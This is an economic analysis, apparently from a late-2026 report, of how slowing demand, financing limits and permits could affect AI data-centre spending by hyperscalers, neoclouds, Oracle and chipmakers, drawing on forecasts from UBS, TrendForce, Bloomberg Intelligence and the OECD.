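During a shortage, slower growth in demand might not reduce building at all. With 60% growth, the operator would have needed 120 new units to serve everybody, which is probably more than it could have got. With 30% growth, it would need about as many as it was already building, and the waiting list would get shorter. Hyperscalers would keep spending, and their free cash flow would stay low. Oracle and the neoclouds could still rent out everything they had. But investors might notice the slower growth and charge neoclouds more for loans, even though every machine was busy. Chipmakers would sell all they could make,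 but their customers would probably order less for later years, and share prices would fall long before sales did.

If growth halved and there was no shortage, the hyperscalers would fare better than their suppliers. At the third quarter's pace, a 37.5% cut would save the four biggest about $79 billion a quarter, once they had worked through existing orders. Alexis Bossard, a fund manager at Edmond de Rothschild, told Masoni that an end to rising capital expenditure would be "a relief for hyperscalers and a negative signal" for chip companies. Bossard has already sold chip shares and bought more of Amazon.

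Hyperscalers could also pass part of the cut on to neoclouds. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) quotes Moerdler's warning that many of the largest neocloud customers are hyperscalers that rent chips only until their own data centres are ready. Suppose a hyperscaler had planned to add 80 units by building 65 and renting 15. If it needs only 50, it can drop all the rentals and cut its own construction by 23%. The neocloud would lose all its new business from that customer and have to find other tenants while its competitors were doing the same. A small fall in rent could leave it unable to pay its debts.

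Oracle would be somewhere in between, because it could hold back on sites it hadn't promised to anyone, but its fortunes would depend on OpenAI. Lenders would mostly be safe where a strong company had signed a long lease, and would probably refuse to finance sites without such a lease. Chipmakers would lose 37.5% of the orders they had expected, or more if operators still had unused chips in storage.

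An outright fall in demand would do far more damage, because operators couldn't cut their orders fast enough. The operator in the example would need only ten new units. If earlier contracts obliged it to take 50, it would have 130 units for customers who wanted 90, and 31% of its capacity would be unused. Rents would fall sharply. Some neoclouds would default, leaving lenders with chips worth far less than their original price. Hyperscalers would write down the value of their data centres but survive, and might buy the neoclouds' sites cheaply. New orders for chips would almost stop.

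Corporate cost-cutting alone is unlikely to cause this. If corporate demand is 37% of the total and everything else stays flat, companies would have to cut their AI use by 27% to reduce total demand by 10%. The labs could also keep paying for computing from their reserves for some time after their customers cut back, so chip orders for future sites would probably fall well before the rent on existing ones.

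### Plans and forecasts in late 2026

The builders had barely cut their plans. In January, the four largest expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. By July the range was $720–745 billion, and in October the top fell to $740 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, which it attributed to late deliveries by suppliers. It will presumably spend most of that money later. Fitzgerald notes that Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Google expects a significant increase.

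Outside forecasts disagree a great deal about 2027 but less about what follows.

| Forecast | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | up 76% to $673 billion | up 25% | up 6% |
| TrendForce, October | Nine cloud providers, four of them Chinese | up 106% to $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | – |
| Projection reported by Ma, October | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | nearly $800 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
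| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | – | up about 40% | up by a high single-digit percentage |

UBS's percentages imply that hyperscalers' spending will rise by about $291 billion in 2026, $168 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2028. The companies' plans for 2026 soon exceeded that forecast, but Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast for 2028, made five months later, is similar to UBS's. Ma presents the projection of $1 trillion a year as a sign that the boom will continue, but even in that projection spending rises by about a quarter in 2027 and then stays flat until 2030.

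Flat spending would still add a lot of capacity, as the example with 80 units a year showed, and would be a shock mainly for the firms that supply the equipment. Empirical Research, an investment research firm, told clients in July that forecasts for chipmakers' revenue had outpaced forecasts for their customers' spending. It argued that either those customers would have to spend more than expected or the chipmakers' growth would have to come from other buyers.

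TrendForce's forecast is the most bullish. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that it implies a rise in capital spending of at least 57% in 2027, partly because components are getting more expensive. Higher prices increase operators' spending without adding computing capacity, so the forecast doesn't necessarily mean a faster build-out.

Forecasters have also underestimated spending before. Between August 2025 and February 2026, analysts raised their estimates of 2027 spending by the 14 largest listed data-centre developers by 56%, according to the research firm BNEF.

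### The December cut to neocloud forecasts

The largest downward revision came in early December. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, now expects neoclouds to spend $754.8 billion from 2027 to 2030 instead of $1.27 trillion, a cut of about 40%, or nearly $130 billion a year. It also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%, according to *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the Taipei Times. So it doesn't seem to expect Microsoft and Amazon to build the capacity that neoclouds can't.

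Bloomberg Intelligence attributed the revision to difficulties with construction, finance and permits, high yields on US government bonds, and a weaker credit market, rather than to weak demand. CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调* (2026) adds problems with power supply, suppliers and the testing of finished sites. If customers want as much computing as before and neoclouds build 40% less of it, the shortage gets worse and rents should rise.

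Demand still plays some part in the explanation, though. The analyst Mandeep Singh said that nearly all the conditions that had favoured rapid expansion until mid-2026, among them accelerating demand, contracts signed early and eager lenders, had since weakened. Expectations about demand also affect financing. A lender that doubts whether a neocloud's customers will still be paying in 2030 will charge a higher interest rate today, which then appears in the forecast as a financing problem.

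Permits are an obstacle that depends less on corporate demand. In July, New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new data centres, for one year, Masoni reports. Empirical Research estimates that about 70% of projects face some local opposition. Bloomberg Intelligence partly attributes its lower forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon to tighter political control after the November elections.

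But reports of delays can exaggerate the problem. SemiAnalysis examined a widely repeated claim about late American data centres and found that almost all of the capacity was at an early, speculative stage. Developers had announced many of these sites without finance, equipment orders or a grid study, so nobody should have expected them to open in 2026.

Neocloud shares fell on the day of the forecast cut, but CoreWeave announced $3 billion of new investment that day from Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested $1 billion in April. Funding construction by selling shares is safer than borrowing, since shareholders can't demand repayment if rents fall.

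### Share prices and the wider economy

In October, investors had reacted more directly to worries about corporate demand. The bank Barclays downgraded three companies that sell servers and storage to businesses, and in one day Dell fell 11%, HPE 8% and NetApp 7%. The selling spread to Oracle, which lost 9%, and CoreWeave, which lost 15%. Kobie (2026) reports in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* that Barclays saw no "meaningful AI inflection yet" among business customers. The bank estimated that companies spend just 5% of their IT budgets on AI, and thought expensive memory chips explained the hardware makers' strong sales better than AI did.

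Barclays was writing about companies that buy equipment for their own buildings. Most corporate AI runs in somebody else's data centre, so demand for tokens can be strong even when server sales to businesses are weak. The 5% figure could mean that companies have little interest in AI or that they have plenty of room to spend more. Barclays hadn't downgraded CoreWeave, so the fall mainly shows how nervous CoreWeave's investors were.

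In its main forecast, published on 4 December, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, expects the world economy to grow by 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028 and counts AI investment among the reasons for its resilience, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The OECD also modelled a bad case in which energy prices stay high and share prices fall further. Growth would then be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) reports. Energy prices account for an unknown part of that reduction, so the figures aren't an estimate of how much an AI slump alone would reduce growth.

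In the OECD's account, reported in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯迪凡, 2026), disappointing profits would lower share prices and make finance more expensive, and companies would then delay or shelve planned data centres. Better chips could also lower the value of existing chips, which companies use as security for loans, and so make it harder for them to borrow again. A wave of corporate AI cuts could start this sequence just by making a few quarterly results disappointing, even if data centres were still full.

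Bloomberg analyst Ana Galvao modelled a harsher case, with a 20% fall in US shares, more expensive credit and a temporary halt to data-centre investment. In that scenario, world output would be 1.3% lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and the US economy would barely grow. Companies usually cut their IT budgets in a recession, so such a slump would probably reduce corporate demand for AI further.

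### Sold-out capacity

Companies that rent out AI computers, by contrast, report little spare capacity. CoreWeave's Michael Intrator said in November that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Thoelcke reports that the television presenter Jim Cramer, after speaking to Intrator, said customers wanted ten times as much capacity for 2027 as CoreWeave could supply. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use.

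Requests are weak evidence of how much customers will eventually buy. If a lab needs 100 units and asks each of five suppliers for all 100, the suppliers together see demand for 500. Customers have good reason to do this in a shortage, and they cancel the extra requests once one supplier delivers.

Prices are much better evidence because they record what customers paid. CoreWeave's prices for older Nvidia chips rose 30–50% in one quarter, and Oracle's customers paid 20% more when they renewed contracts. Neither increase would have happened if operators had many idle machines. These prices count against the idea that corporate caps had already weakened the market for computing by the autumn. But they reflect conditions when the contracts were signed, and a site ordered today may not open for a year or two.

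Amazon's managers believe AWS can grow by more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028, so they are not planning for a slowdown. If AWS also replaces a fifth of its machines each year, then by the formula at the start of this section it would need to add about 60% of its existing capacity in each of those years. If it grew by 20% instead, it would need to add only 40%, so its construction would be a third lower than planned.

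### Whether a slower pace would prolong the boom

Ed Yardeni, an investment strategist, accepts that money, electricity and politics are holding back construction, and calls these limits "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". When capital is scarce, investors choose projects more carefully and there is less danger of building too much.

An example shows what Yardeni means. Suppose capacity has to grow from 100 units to 400 and demand then stops growing. If operators add 100 units a year on top of replacements, they reach 400 in three years. They buy 160 units in the third year and then only 80 a year as replacements, so chip sales fall by half. If they add 50 a year instead, they reach 400 in six years. They buy 120 units in the sixth year, and sales then fall by a third.

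Building slowly also limits the damage if the forecast is wrong. If demand levelled off at 250 units after two years, the fast builders would have 300 units, a sixth of them idle, while the slow builders would have 200 and customers still waiting.

Economists at Oxford Economics see another benefit in a slower build-out. It would reduce demand for chips and other components, which would ease inflation and some of the upward pressure on long-term interest rates. Lower rates would help the companies that borrow to build data centres.

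The argument is stronger for the industry as a whole than for its weaker companies. A neocloud that has borrowed $8 billion at 9% pays $720 million in interest for each year its site opens late, with no rent coming in. Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to keep access to finance, and Ma notes that the neoclouds may have to pull back. The boom could therefore last longer while several of the companies now building data centres go bankrupt.

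Delays help only if they spread construction out. If many projects planned for 2027 have to wait for power connections and permits, and the approvals then arrive together, the sites could all open in 2029. Their owners would have planned them using 2026 demand forecasts and would have to find tenants for all of them at once.
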